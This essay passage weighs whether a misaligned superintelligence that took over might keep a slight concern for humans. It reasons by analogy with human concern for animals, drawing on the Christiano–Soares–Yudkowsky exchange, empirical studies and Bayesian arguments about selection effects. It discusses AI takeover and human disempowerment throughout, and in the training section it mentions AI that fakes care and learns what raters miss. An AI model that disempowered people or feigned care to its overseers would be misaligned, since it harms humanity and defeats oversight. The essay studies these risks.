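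Weaker parties have sometimes done well by playing stronger ones off against each other. One commenter on Soares's post doubted that this would help humans for long. He expected competing groups of AIs to still coordinate to disempower people, and compared them with the colonial powers, which constantly fought one another while conquering everyone else.

Humans would have bargaining power mainly before a takeover, while they still control the computers and the electricity. Afterwards they would depend on the AI to keep its word.

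### Humans as the makers of AI

Humans are creating AI, whereas animals did not create humans, and this difference probably favours humans. Christiano thinks there are many ways an AI might come to care slightly about "a civilization that created you", especially one that it had dealt with and that had once looked like an important actor in the world.

How much it favours them is hard to judge, because human history contains no similar case. The other great apes are humans' closest relatives, but they did not create humans. Every species of them is endangered, though people have at least given them more protection than rats. An AI might also resent its makers, who will have tested it, altered it and shut down its predecessors. Christiano allows that an AI's slight preference about humans could go "one way or the other". Whether any of this would matter to an AI depends on how training forms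 its preferences.

### The living world

Humans need soil, clean water, pollinating insects and breathable air. This need protects many wild creatures that nobody cares about and explains a good part of the spending on nature described earlier. It also limits how badly one group of people can damage another's surroundings. For example, India can't make the air over North Sentinel unbreathable without doing the same to its own cities.

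An AI that runs on electricity may need none of these things. Christiano thinks it much more plausible that the by-products of very fast industrialization would ruin the climate than that people would freeze because a Dyson sphere blocked the sun, although Soares is right that either would be enough to kill them. Soares also sees the living world as fuel. He recalls, though he says he hasn't checked the figure for years, that burning a square metre of it releases about ten times the energy that the same area receives from sunlight in a day.

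People displaced wild mammals largely because both needed places with water, good soil and a mild climate. Machines could work in deserts or in orbit, so they might compete with humans for living space less than humans compete with elephants. But an AI that didn't care about humans would have no reason to stay in those places. On balance, this difference counts against humans. Weaker beings can survive without anyone's kindness in places the stronger side has little use for, and machines that can work almost anywhere would take away that protection.

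### A wider gap in ability

The gap in capability between a superintelligence and humans might be much larger than the gap between humans and cows, which would change nearly every condition in the table. Humans would be less of a threat to the AI, and looking after them would take fewer resources. But they would also be less useful, and the AI could more easily make something it liked better than humans.

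It is harder to predict how a gap in ability would affect concern itself. Human concern weakens as animals become more different from us. People have run famous campaigns to protect whales, while a paper in *Science* on the screwworm mostly supported eradicating it. But whales are both cleverer than flies and more like people in other ways, so the record can't show that the gap in ability is what weakens concern.

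People ignore ants partly because noticing them takes time and effort. A builder doesn't search the ground for nests before he pours concrete, because he doesn't think the ants are worth the time. A superintelligence could find every human on a building site and work out what each of them wanted with almost no effort. A wider gap in ability would therefore help humans if the AI cared about them even slightly, but would only make them easier to remove if it didn't care at all.

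## Where does human concern for animals come from?

Natural selection easily explains why people look after their children and help their allies, but not why someone would drive an injured hedgehog to a vet. The usual answer is that people evolved certain feelings for dealing with one another, and that animals happen to trigger them too. Culture then strengthens those feelings towards some species and weakens them towards others.

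In 1871, Charles Darwin called sympathy for the lower animals one of the most recent moral qualities that humans had acquired. He thought it arose "incidentally" as human sympathies grew more tender, and then spread to the young through instruction and example. *The Complexity of the Human–Animal Bond*, a review of research on people and their animals, reproduces the passage.

### Parental care

Human infants are helpless for years, so parents who felt drawn to large eyes, round faces and clumsy movements probably raised more of their children to adulthood. The feeling responds to those cues whether or not the creature is human, so puppies and seal pups, which have many of them, get some of the same tenderness. The cues can be crude. One face-detecting area of the brainstem seems to respond to little more than three dark blobs in an inverted triangle.

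Other animals also mistakenly care for the young of other species. Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre (2019), in *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time*, cite wild capuchin monkeys that adopted a marmoset and Caspian terns that raised a gull chick. Cuckoos rely on other birds making this mistake to get their chicks raised. Parental care can evidently extend to another species without help from culture, since terns have no religions or charities that encourage kindness to animals.

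But such adoptions are rare, and most are between fairly close relatives. Parental feeling also explains concern for panda cubs much better than concern for sharks or old trees, which some people work hard to protect.

### Empathy and resemblance

People partly predict what others will do by imagining themselves in the same position. On one account of empathy, they use their own fear or pain as a model of the other person's, and because feeling that pain is unpleasant, they want to relieve it. If this account is right, empathy should be weaker for species whose faces, postures and cries are less like a human's.

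Miralles and his co-authors tested this prediction with photographs of 52 species: humans, 46 other animals, four plants and a fungus. They left out domestic species, which people have bred partly for their looks, and used only adults, because juvenile features are known to raise empathy. About 3,500 people took part online, and the analysis covered 2,347 European adults. Each participant saw 22 pairs of pictures. Roughly half the participants picked the creature in each pair whose feelings they felt better able to understand, and the rest picked the one they would save if both were in danger of death.

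People were more likely to empathize with a species, and to choose to save it, if its ancestors split from ours more recently. Raters chose the highest-scoring species for empathy 91% of the time it appeared and the lowest-scoring 12% of the time. Scores fell steadily for species that split off up to about 600 million years ago and then levelled off, so people hardly distinguished between creatures without an obvious head. People mostly chose to save the species they empathized with (a correlation of 0.87).

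The exceptions suggest that empathy isn't the only influence on which organisms people choose to save. Raters were much less willing to save the tick than its relatives, presumably because it is a parasite, and more willing to save the oak than other plants. They were also more willing to save the great white shark than its empathy score would predict. Their choices varied with their diet, pets and opinion of hunting.

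The survey has two serious limits. Raters had to choose one creature from each pair, so the scores rank species but don't measure how much the raters cared about any of them. All the raters were also European, so Miralles and colleagues want to repeat the survey with hunter-gatherers and herders.

It's also unclear whether resemblance itself matters, or only a few features that tend to go with it. People may love elephants for their faces and the way they move, although elephants are not much like people. Ragusa (2025) argues in *Why Humans Prefer Phylogenetically Closer Species* that people also often feel more compassion once they learn how clever octopuses are or how some fish care for their young. Either way, a concern that grows out of modelling others on oneself favours beings that seem familiar, and humans might not seem familiar to an AI.

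### Alliance and reputation

People prefer kind friends and partners, so it helps to be seen as kind. Feeding a stray dog could be a way to show kindness with little effort. Understanding animals may also have helped people more directly, since a hunter who can read a wild animal's mood is more likely to catch it and less likely to get hurt.

There is little evidence that human concern for animals comes from an instinct for making allies. Such an instinct gives people a clear reason to favour humans, who can reciprocate, but a much weaker reason to care about hedgehogs. Caviola, Everett and Faber (2018), in *The Moral Standing of Animals*, point out that people give full moral standing to humans with very severe mental disabilities, who can't reciprocate either. The ability to reciprocate therefore can't be what decides who counts morally.

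Reputation might still explain some generosity towards animals. A good test would compare what people do for animals in public with what they do when nobody can find out. A large difference would weaken the hopeful argument about AI, because a superintelligence that had taken over would no longer need a good reputation.

### Pets, stories and upbringing

Wilks and Caviola (2021) found that young children showed more concern for animals than adults did, which suggests that adults are not the main source of this concern through teaching. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, they told 207 children aged five to nine, and 222 American adults, that two boats were sinking and that they could save only one. One boat held people and the other held dogs or pigs, in numbers from one to 100.

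When choosing between one person and 100 dogs, 71% of the children saved the dogs, while 61% of the adults saved the person. (The abstract's claim that "almost all adults" saved the person overstates the result for dogs.) When the choice was between one person and one dog, 35% of the children chose the person, 28% chose the dog and the rest couldn't decide. Among adults, 85% chose the person. Both groups were less willing to save pigs, but the children were still much more willing than the adults.

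The result held after the researchers removed children who had saved ten plates instead of a person, so the children weren't just picking the bigger number. The children also didn't credit animals with more intelligence or sensitivity to pain than the adults did. When the researchers asked another 61 children and 64 adults what a man who always does the right thing would choose, the answers followed a similar pattern.

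Newer studies mostly support this finding. Paruzel-Czachura (2024) extended it to Poland, and a British survey summarized by TABLE, a platform for research on food, found that children were less likely than adults to class farm animals as food. In *Becoming Speciesist*, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of species from that of intelligence. They told children and adults in the United States and Spain about a magical snowfall that had made some humans and some monkeys very clever and others much less clever, while leaving all equally able to suffer. Children in both countries favoured humans less than adults did, even when the human and the monkey were equally clever.

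In the American sample, adults also saved the more intelligent of two humans and the more intelligent of two monkeys. The children showed no significant preference. Adults' concern therefore seems to depend on intelligence as well as species. A superintelligence that shared this preference for intelligence would have one more reason to rank humans low.

All these choices were hypothetical, and they don't show that children are born caring about animals. Wilks and her co-authors note that most young children in rich cities meet animals as friendly characters in stories and know little about slaughterhouses. They think people learn later, probably in adolescence, that humans are special. They found no change between ages five and nine, but in other studies ten-year-olds already put humans closer to the centre of their concern than five-year-olds did. Upbringing may therefore teach children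 affection for animals and later give them a reason to override it.

Living with animals seems to increase concern for them, although cause and effect are hard to separate. In one study, children chose whether to save humans in one boat or dogs in another, and their choices were scored from about −15 (always choosing the dogs) to 15 (always choosing the humans). Children who were regularly around dogs averaged −2.3, while other children averaged 2.4. The difference was not statistically significant in a smaller second study. Parents who like animals are also more likely to get a dog, and may pass on that liking whether or not they have one. Miralles and his co-authors suggest that compassion came before domestication, with early humans taking in orphaned animals. Living beside animals also doesn't necessarily stop people from eating them, as farmers have done with pigs for thousands of years.

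Culture most clearly affects which animals people care about. Many Hindus revere cows, which Americans eat. People in some places eat dogs, while others treat them as family and eat pigs, which are about as intelligent. People in Western countries once ate horsemeat routinely and now mostly don't. Jain teaching extends protection to insects, and Britain's Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822. An inherited response to faces could not produce all these differences, so religion, law and campaigning must account for a good part of them. But these influences may work by directing feelings people already have.

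### Concern at the dinner table

Most people eat animals even though they dislike hurting them. *Don't Mind Meat?* (Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues, 2012) proposed that people ease this conflict by telling themselves that the animals they eat have little mental life. This would reduce cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own beliefs.

*Don't mind meat?* reports three studies. In the first, people attributed weaker mental abilities to the animals they considered suitable to eat. That could simply mean that people prefer to eat animals with simpler minds, so the other two studies kept the animals the same and changed the circumstances. In the second, meat eaters attributed less of a mind to farm animals that were going to become meat than to animals grazing in a field. In the third, people who expected to eat beef shortly rated the animals' minds lower than they had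 before, and lower than people who expected to eat an apple did.

An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. In *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status* (2010), people who had just eaten dried beef felt less obligation to show concern for animals in general than people who had eaten dried nuts. *Who Denies Animal Mind in Response to the Meat Paradox?* (2024) reports that studies extending the 2012 work have had broadly similar results.

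These findings make a small concern look less dependable than we would expect from how little it takes to act on it. The experiments suggest that the man who eats chicken but would pay ten cents to spare one may offer less after dinner than before. A weak being could then lose its protection, even where protecting it would take little, because the stronger party had got used to harming others like it.

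Still, the experiments measured opinions on questionnaires around the time of a snack, so they don't show a lasting change in values. The proposed mechanism also depends on human discomfort with inconsistency. An agent without that discomfort could eat cows and value them as much as before.

### Differences between people

Most of the findings so far are averages, which don't show individual differences. Caviola and colleagues (2018) built a questionnaire to measure speciesism, the practice of giving beings different moral worth because of their species. It asks how far people agree with statements such as "Morally, animals always count for less than humans." Across five studies of students and online volunteers, scores differed widely between people. A person's score was fairly stable over four weeks, and it predicted donations of money and time to help animals, as well as food choices.

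People valued some species less than others even after the researchers accounted for people's beliefs about each species' intelligence and capacity to suffer. High scorers also tended to score higher on measures of racism and sexism and to approve of some groups dominating others. This suggests that these prejudices share a root in attitudes towards anyone outside one's own group, though a correlation can't establish that.

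The same person's concern for animals also shifts with how they think. Caviola and Capraro (2020), in *Liking but devaluing animals*, found that people favoured dogs over other animals more strongly when asked to think emotionally than when asked to deliberate. They suggest that emotional responses depend on how likeable an animal is, while people who deliberate rank humans first and value dogs, pigs, elephants and chimpanzees roughly equally.

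A devoted minority can fund an animal sanctuary or get a law passed while everyone else is indifferent, so human spending on animals is a poor guide to what any one human would do. If a single AI held all the power and didn't care about humans, there would be no such minority to make up for it.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska and killed perhaps 250,000 birds. Exxon expected officials to use a survey to price the damage, and it hired researchers to examine whether such surveys could be trusted. For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked shoppers in two Atlanta malls how much they would pay to cover ponds of waste oil in which migrating ducks and geese were dying. Some shoppers read that the covers would save 2,000 birds, others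 20,000 and others 200,000.

The number hardly affected the answers. Two other researchers, Schkade and Payne, later gave the same questionnaire to 87 people who reasoned aloud as they answered, and the pattern was less clear.

| Birds saved | Share of the population stated | Mean offer, mall survey | Median offer, mall survey | Mean offer, thinking aloud | Same, without the two largest offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
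| 2,000 | Much less than 1% | $80 | $25 | $84 | $54 |
| 20,000 | Less than 1% | $78 | $25 | $62 | $62 |
| 200,000 | About 2% | $88 | $25 | $122 | $88 |

Economists use the term "insensitivity to scope" for this tendency not to offer much more money for a much larger amount of a good thing. Exxon had an obvious interest in the result, although the researchers say the company did not influence their work. They also had to exclude about 29% of the answers, mostly because people gave no figure.

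*Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (Carson, 1997) is the best-known reply. Carson had a stake in the debate because he had worked on Alaska's survey of the Exxon Valdez spill. He noted that the questionnaire also gave bird deaths as a share of the population. A respondent who cared about the survival of the population, and not about each bird, could reasonably have seen little difference between "much less than 1%" and "about 2%".

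When Carson reanalysed the mall data without the most extreme answers, offers rose with the share of birds saved. He also counted more than 30 other tests and argued that careful surveys can avoid the problem. But these tests measure only whether people offer more money to save more, not whether their offers rise in proportion. On Carson's fitted line, saving a hundred times as many birds raises the offer by about a third.

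Later results are mixed. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, asked people what they would pay to prevent oil spills of four sizes in Arctic Norway. Their main analysis didn't clearly show whether people would pay more to prevent larger spills. In *The effects of embodying wildlife in virtual reality on conservation behaviors*, an experiment with only 60 participants, people who saw one sea turtle in danger gave $2.90 on average, while those who saw seven gave $1.86. *Compassion Fade* describes a similar decline in sympathy as the number of needy children rises, so the pattern isn't limited to concern for animals.

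*Music, pandas, and muggers* (2004) proposes that when people value something by feeling, they respond strongly to whether it is there and barely to how much of it there is, and that the amount matters more consistently when they calculate. FORRT's database of replications lists one attempt to repeat the work, with a mixed outcome. That attempt supported the effect for gifts of music books, but the effect was small.

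A superintelligence would presumably be good at calculating, but its concern for humans might still follow the same pattern, rising sharply between nobody and somebody and increasing little after that. Such a concern would be enough to save some people but might not save many. An agent that valued eight billion humans hardly more than 2,000 would have little reason to keep the rest if keeping each one required it to give something up.

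## How much can one species tell us about other minds?

Nearly all the evidence about concern for weaker beings comes from one species. One case can still be informative if other cases are like it. A chemist who melts one sample of a new compound can be fairly sure at what temperature the next will melt, because samples of a compound are alike, but a tourist who meets one rude waiter has learned much less about waiters. How much humans can tell us about other minds depends on how alike minds are. It also depends on how the human case came to our attention, because the way we observe or choose a case can favour one result, which statisticians call a selection effect.

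### The Texas sharpshooter

One objection to Christiano is that any evolved species might look at its own quirks and suppose that other minds share them. This would be the Texas sharpshooter fallacy, named after a joke about a man who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. Humans, for example, might conclude that AIs will probably like art because humans do. Other species would conclude the same about whatever odd things they happened to like, and nearly all of them would be wrong.

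Christiano raised this objection himself to answer it. He agrees that it would defeat an argument about art, since humans only think to ask about art because they like it. But any species about to build a powerful AI has a reason to ask whether the AI will kill it or be kind to it, so humans would have had reason to ask even if they had turned out to be unkind.

The reply is strongest when "kind" has a broad meaning. Soares found it plausible for an AI that grants weaker beings their wishes within some budget. He was much more sceptical about an AI that does right by them in the way humans would find reasonable, because that standard is closer to one chosen to match the human version of kindness.

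A selection effect could also arise if only cooperative, caring species ever get as far as building AI. Every species that asks the question would then be kind, however rare kindness may be. Astronomers face the same problem with life on other planets, and Balbi and Lingam (2023), in *Beyond Mediocrity*, illustrate it with an urn that holds red and white balls in unknown proportions. If you draw one ball at random and it is white, white balls are probably common. But suppose you sleep while someone else draws ball after ball and wakes you only for a white one. You would see a white ball whether the urn held one of them or a million, so you learn only that it held at least one.

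The human case seems to lie somewhere between these two draws. Building AI takes chip factories, universities and trade among millions of strangers, and it is hard to imagine a solitary species managing that. But this is cooperation among peers, who can return favours, and Christiano's argument needs concern for beings who can't. Americans cooperated well enough to build railways, for example, but also used them to ship bison hides. Still, if human concern for animals is a by-product of feelings that people evolved for one another, species cooperative enough to build AI should be somewhat more likely than others to care about weaker beings.

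A species wouldn't have to be kind to ask whether its AI would be kind, either. A ruthless species would have more reason than humans to fear its AI, since it would know how it had treated weaker beings. It might give up hope because of that record, or skip the question of kindness and ask only how to keep the AI locked up. So Christiano's reply holds only if uncaring species have a decent chance of reaching the point where the question comes up.

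### Pandas, moas and marking one's own work

People who think about how humans treat animals mostly think of animals that still exist. Pandas are famous, but few people outside New Zealand think much about the moas, giant flightless birds that Polynesian settlers hunted to extinction about six centuries ago. This survivorship bias makes humans look gentler than they have been. The studies of rescued birds and mammals have less of this bias because they included species that went extinct as well as those that survived. But they covered only recent decades, when many of the species least able to live alongside people were already extinct.

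The spending figures don't have this problem, but they come from an unusually rich period. Christiano's calculation would presumably have given a smaller answer in 1600.

Writers can also choose examples that suit their outlook, such as sanctuaries if they are hopeful or slaughterhouses if they are gloomy. A few well-documented cases are enough to show that humans have some small concern, but hand-picked cases are much less reliable for estimating how often the weak survive. Shares of world output are a better guide than anecdotes, since the total includes what people spend on slaughterhouses.

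Humans also judge their own kindness, using a definition and measures they chose without any input from animals. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suspect that a technologically mature humanity wouldn't leave nature as it is. People might at least anaesthetise creatures that larvae are eating alive, if they let the larvae exist at all. That may be good, but it is not quite the same as giving existing creatures what they want.

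Soares told Christiano that he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same $5 could satisfy them in a way that eventually led the fish to "learning the meaning of friendship". He thinks human concern is full of such wishes to improve the beneficiary. If he is right, humans don't have the property Christiano was talking about, and there are no known cases of it rather than one. This seems too strong a claim about ordinary people, many of whom put out seed for birds without wanting to improve them. But it does make "humans are kind" a less certain observation than "the ball is white".

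Eight billion people don't count as that many independent cases, because they share ancestors, nearly all their genes and a good deal of culture. *What's the trouble with anthropic reasoning?*, a cosmology paper, raises a similar doubt by asking whether all of human civilization should count as one observer.

There is a standard formula for this. If *n* cases all have a correlation of *r* with one another, they carry about as much information about the average as this many independent cases:

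*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

When *n* is very large, the equivalent number of independent cases is close to 1/*r*. If half the variation in concern among minds lies between species and half within them, *r* is 0.5, and eight billion humans provide as much evidence as two independent cases. Nobody can measure *r* by studying one species, so surveying more humans wouldn't settle the matter.

A second, unrelated species would help far more. *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* (2011) makes this point about the origin of life. People could only find themselves on a planet where life had started, but it didn't have to have started twice, so evidence of a second origin would be free of the selection effect. The terns that raised a gull chick are weak evidence of a similar kind, since birds and mammals probably evolved parental care separately.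 But terns don't dominate other species, and raising a chick in the nest is very different from caring about a whole species in one's power.

### The arithmetic of one case

A small example shows how much these selection problems matter. Suppose small concern arises either in half of all minds or in one in 1,000, and you think the two are equally likely before looking at humans. Then you observe one species, which nobody selected for its kindness, and it is kind.

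That observation had a probability of 0.5 if concern is common and 0.001 if it is rare, so it favours "common" by 500 to one. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

P(common | kind) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.001) ≈ 0.998

The next mind then has a chance of about 0.998 × 0.5 + 0.002 × 0.001, or just under 50%.

Now suppose that only kind species ever get to ask this question. We would then observe a kind species under either hypothesis, so we learn nothing from the observation and the odds stay even. The chance that the next mind is kind is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.001, or about 25%. *Origins of Life* (2017) applies the same reasoning to biology. If observers can only find themselves on a living planet, they can't use the existence of life on Earth to distinguish a universe full of life from one where it arose once.

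For someone who began only 1% confident that kindness is common, one unselected kind species raises the chance that the next mind is kind to about 42%, but a guaranteed one leaves it at about 0.6%.

We can also put in a leaky filter, by supposing that unkind species do reach the question but less often than kind ones.

| How the kind species came to be observed | Next mind, starting from even odds | Next mind, starting from 1% belief in "common" |
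|---|---|---|
| No selection | 50% | 42% |
| Unkind species a tenth as likely to ask | 49% | 24% |
| Unkind species a hundredth as likely to ask | 46% | 5% |
| Only kind species ask | 25% | 0.6% |

Selection matters greatly to a sceptic, but barely affects someone who started with an open mind unless the filter is nearly perfect. The values in the two columns are close in the top row but differ by a factor of forty in the bottom row. So a sceptic and an optimist who agree about every fact of human history can still disagree about AI, and the weaker they think the human evidence is, the more their starting beliefs will keep them apart.

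The numbers for the two hypotheses are invented, and a different pair would change the answers. Results in real research on life also depend on the starting assumptions. Balbi and Lingam calculated a plausible lower limit for the chance of life starting on a suitable planet, given that it started on Earth and assuming the galaxy has 10,000 such planets. With a prior (a starting distribution of belief) that favours common life, the limit at 95% confidence was about 5%, the same as before they counted the evidence. With a prior that gives equal weight to every order of magnitude, it was about 1 in 18,000. With a pessimistic prior, it was about four in a million billion.

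### Which minds belong together

The example treats an AI as the next ball from the same urn as humans. It might come from a different urn. Let *c* be the probability that AIs belong to the same class as humans, in the sense that whatever makes concern common or rare in one makes it so in the other. Let *h* be the chance worked out from the human case, and *a* the chance that an AI outside the class would have a small concern anyway. Then the chance for an AI is

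*c* × *h* + (1 − *c*) × *a*

If we use the most hopeful figure from the table, 50%, and assume that AIs outside the class never care (*a* = 0), the chance falls to 25% when *c* is one half and to 5% when *c* is a tenth. Lowering it to 0.1% by changing *c* alone would require being 99.8% sure that AIs are in a different class. Setting *a* to zero is pessimistic, because an AI unlike humans could still care for reasons of its own. If *a* were 10%, the chance would be 14% even with *c* at a tenth.

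Anthropic reasoning studies how to allow for the fact that evidence needs an observer. Many writers on the subject advise reasoning as if you were a random member of some "reference class" of observers, and writers in the field have argued for decades about how to choose that class. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* objects that this choice is more arbitrary than the choice of a prior, because a prior at least expresses a belief about the world. Balbi and Lingam see no obvious class that suits every problem.

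Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, are less worried, arguing that a reference class only has to be large enough for the question. They imagine Alice, who has spent her life in a jail cell and knows only that she was born in Wales and that another country, the United States, exists. If she starts with no idea how the two countries' combined population is split, her own birth should raise her probability that Wales has more people from 1/2 to 3/4. Wales in fact has fewer, but her inference would be reasonable. If her class contained only Welsh people, she could not learn anything from her birth about which country has more people. Brewer and his co-authors argue that widening the class beyond the two countries would not change her conclusion about them.

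Applied to kindness, that standard seems to require a class that includes unkind species, even those that never build an AI. This would favour the higher figures in the table. So would the self-indication assumption, which counts your own existence as evidence for whatever hypothesis makes it more likely. If only kind species ask, there are 500 times as many askers when kindness is common, so the fact of asking would restore the figures in the top row. But Brewer and colleagues point out that the assumption, used on its own, leads people to prefer almost any theory that fills the universe with observers. The bottom row of the table is therefore disputed, and it would be rash to rely on it or to dismiss it.

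Whether AIs belong in the same class as humans is at least partly a factual question about what produces concern, and none of this settles it. Christiano's class includes minds formed by any messy process, including training. Yudkowsky's is much narrower. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes him as calling niceness specific "to humans, or at least to evolved creatures". *Apocalypse Now?* (2016), a paper on predicting human extinction, warns against defining a class around what you have already seen, and calls doing so the "posterior selection fallacy". Both Christiano and Yudkowsky can be suspected of this, since they drew their boundaries knowing that humans were inside.

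Humans differ in how they treat animals and each other. In a later discussion of the exchange, one commenter objected that humanity produced both St Francis, who preached to animals, and Spinoza, who saw no wrong in using them as people please. It also produced Gandhi and Hitler, each of whom millions of ordinary people followed. An AI that took after humans might take after any of these people, so we can't predict how it would treat us from the claim that humans are kind.

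This is a good reason not to treat human kindness as a fixed quantity, but it does less damage to the claim about very small amounts of kindness. Hitler's government passed a law protecting animals in 1933, so even a regime of mass murderers could show the sort of concern Christiano meant. The regime killed its victims because it wanted them dead, and Christiano's claim didn't cover spite. A small amount of concern may not protect people from a mind that wants to harm them, but the example suggests that such concern is more widespread than goodness.

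### Where the starting odds come from

Soares tried to paraphrase Christiano's reasoning. Humans are the only minds seen so far, and they ended up caring a little about weaker beings, so perhaps the chance of this happening again starts at around 50%. On this view, arguments that human kindness depended on the particulars of human history might lower the chance to 10%, but they shouldn't lower it to 0.1%, especially when the preferences in question are so weak.

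In the example, there are only a few ways to get from 50% to about 0.1%. One is a nearly perfect filter together with a sceptical prior. Another is near-certainty that AIs are in a different class and that, for other reasons, they don't care. Without either, a person would have to start out extremely confident that kindness is rare. To end up at 0.2% after seeing one unselected kind species, their prior that kindness is common would have to have been about four in a million.

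In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares argues for a low prior on other minds being nice, because human niceness is full of details that would differ in another mind. Yudkowsky has likewise listed about ten features of human history that helped to make people kind. Such a list can support opposite conclusions, depending on how the features combine. Suppose each of ten independent features has an even chance of favouring kindness in a given species. Kindness would then appear in one species in 1,024 if it needs all ten, but in 62% of species if any five are enough.

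Christiano thinks the features on Yudkowsky's list mostly contribute to kindness separately, and that nobody has shown why kindness should need all of them. Other species would then have their own mix of accidental features that favor kindness. He also thinks that a mind with a jumble of preferences has many chances to include a kind one, and that guesses about minds in general are weaker evidence than the one mind we have seen. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the jumble is itself unusual. They think the human habit of picking up preferences from the ideas around us looks like "an idiosyncratic human quirk", perhaps connected with peer pressure and tribal life.

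The two sides were closer on some points than their slogans suggest. Soares told Christiano that he wasn't sure he would put the chance of people ending up dead above 90%. He also said the exchange had moved him somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI would keep existing humans around and alter them to its taste. He said Christiano's argument plausibly supported a chance of at least one in 1,000 for that outcome.

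In a debate with the programmer George Hotz, Yudkowsky said that aliens he knew nothing else about had roughly a 5% chance of being nice. That is fifty times the 0.1% that Christiano meant to rule out. Yudkowsky's estimate for AIs is close to zero because he doesn't think they belong in the same category as aliens.

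## Would AI training produce a similar small concern?

Developers train a language model with gradient descent, an automatic procedure that works out how a slight change to each of the model's numbers would have improved its output, then makes those changes. They use it in roughly three stages. Pretraining teaches the model to predict text, most of it written by people. Feedback training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that people or other AIs prefer. In task training, the model attempts problems such as repairing a program and earns a reward when its attempt passes an automatic check. Feedback training and task training are both forms of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from scores.

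Pretraining is the stage most like an upbringing. In his interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever described its material as "the whole world as projected by people onto text". He thought pretraining was meant to play the role of both childhood and evolution, but he saw big differences. A fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data a model is trained on and knows much less, yet somehow knows it more deeply. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone can raise an AI like a child, because culture shaped human values by acting on a particular kind of brain, and another species would have reacted differently to the same events.

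Feedback training is closer to the pressure on early humans to be liked, except that the judges include the humans whose survival is in question, as if cows had spent thousands of years choosing which farmers could have children. This should favour AI that cares about humans, though it might also produce AI that is very good at seeming to care. Task training has no such judges. A task such as fixing a broken program usually involves nobody weak to be kind to, so the reward neither favours nor discourages concern.

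One participant in the forum discussion *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* expected an AI agent built on a language model to start out about as kind as people, who build nature reserves. He thought known methods could then make it much kinder or much less kind. Another replied that a model's kind-looking output doesn't come from the sort of thinking that makes a person act kindly.

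### Yudkowsky's list

Yudkowsky's case that trained AIs would lack kindness rests on a list of accidents that gave it to humans. He and Soares set out a version in *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and a shorter one in *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?* Together with the items Christiano was answering in 2023, the main ones are these:

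| Feature of human history | How it may have led to kindness | Counterpart in AI training |
|---|---|---|
| People guessed at others' thoughts by using their own brains as a model | Imagining someone else's pain is unpleasant | None at the start, since the network has no humanlike brain |
| People traded favours and needed allies in small groups | It paid to be good to whoever was nearby | Raters reward helpful answers |
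| People couldn't keep exact track of favours and kinship | Goodwill spread to those who hadn't earned it | Weak, since an AI could keep exact accounts |
| People had a limited ability to deceive one another | Being a friend was easier than faking it | Weak, if the AI learns what raters fail to notice |
| Kind feelings evolved before skilled reasoning | They were in place before people could calculate without them | Missing, if training continues as the AI grows smart |
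| Religions taught that all souls are equal, and people believed in objective morality | Concern spread to strangers | Present only as text to predict |

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think even evolution would reliably repeat this. They imagine aliens who were good at mathematics before they lived in large groups, and so might have an instinct for whether another individual shares half their ancestry or an eighth. Such aliens might ally only with relatives or by explicit agreement, and never develop a general warmth towards whoever was around. Intelligent social insects might not need that warmth either, because the workers in a colony are so closely related.

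The item about religion is the least convincing here. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Christian universalism played a real part in ending slavery, and they are unsure whether a society can stay universalist for long without a religion to support it. But ending slavery took far more than a small concern. People might have needed a religion to give up something valuable for strangers without needing one for a small concern, such as steering around a hedgehog.

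Yudkowsky and Soares would be saddened but not shocked if only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders like us. They think such care is much less likely to appear spontaneously in an AI trained on artificial problems and human text. They compare expecting it to expecting a robot arm to be soft and full of blood. The reasons biological arms need blood don't apply to steel and electric motors.

Biologists could test part of this list on other animals. The terns that raised a gull chick presumably had little skill at reading minds, so at least one form of care for outsiders doesn't need the whole list. Lions live in groups and have allies, yet they routinely kill other lions' cubs. If care for unrelated creatures appeared in many species that lacked most of the features, the list would look like just one of several ways such care can arise. Yudkowsky would have a much stronger case if it appeared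 only in species with nearly all of them.

### Christiano's reply

If the items on the list mostly contribute separately, as Christiano thinks, a long list makes human kindness look less like a fluke. A simple model shows why. Suppose a species' kindness is the sum of *n* independent influences, and that each has an average of *m* and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of *s*. The total then averages *nm*, with a standard deviation of *s*√*n*, so its spread relative to its average is

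*s* / (*m*√*n*)

With ten influences this is just under a third of what it would be with one. Extreme species become rarer, and humans are less likely to be one of them. But the result depends on *m* being above zero. If accidents of history make species crueller as often as they make them kinder, adding more accidents doesn't make kindness typical. The model also applies to AIs only if they have a comparable set of influences.

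Christiano argues that training favors kindness in AIs too, because being kind to humans is a very good strategy for an AI in training. Developers also train it to imitate people, who are known to be kind, and the people it deals with strongly expect it to appear kind. He can imagine AIs having the same debate about evolved beings and agreeing that it would be stupid to expect kindness from them.

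Yudkowsky expects these pressures to produce something other than kindness, just as natural selection for finding food and having offspring produced people who like ice cream and use condoms. Christiano finds this inconsistent because, on Yudkowsky's own account, similar and apparently weaker pressures left humans with a kindness that lasted into conditions their ancestors never met. Christiano could accept a chance of about 50%, or somewhat less, that AIs have a little kindness, but he thinks a figure near zero "seems like a joke".

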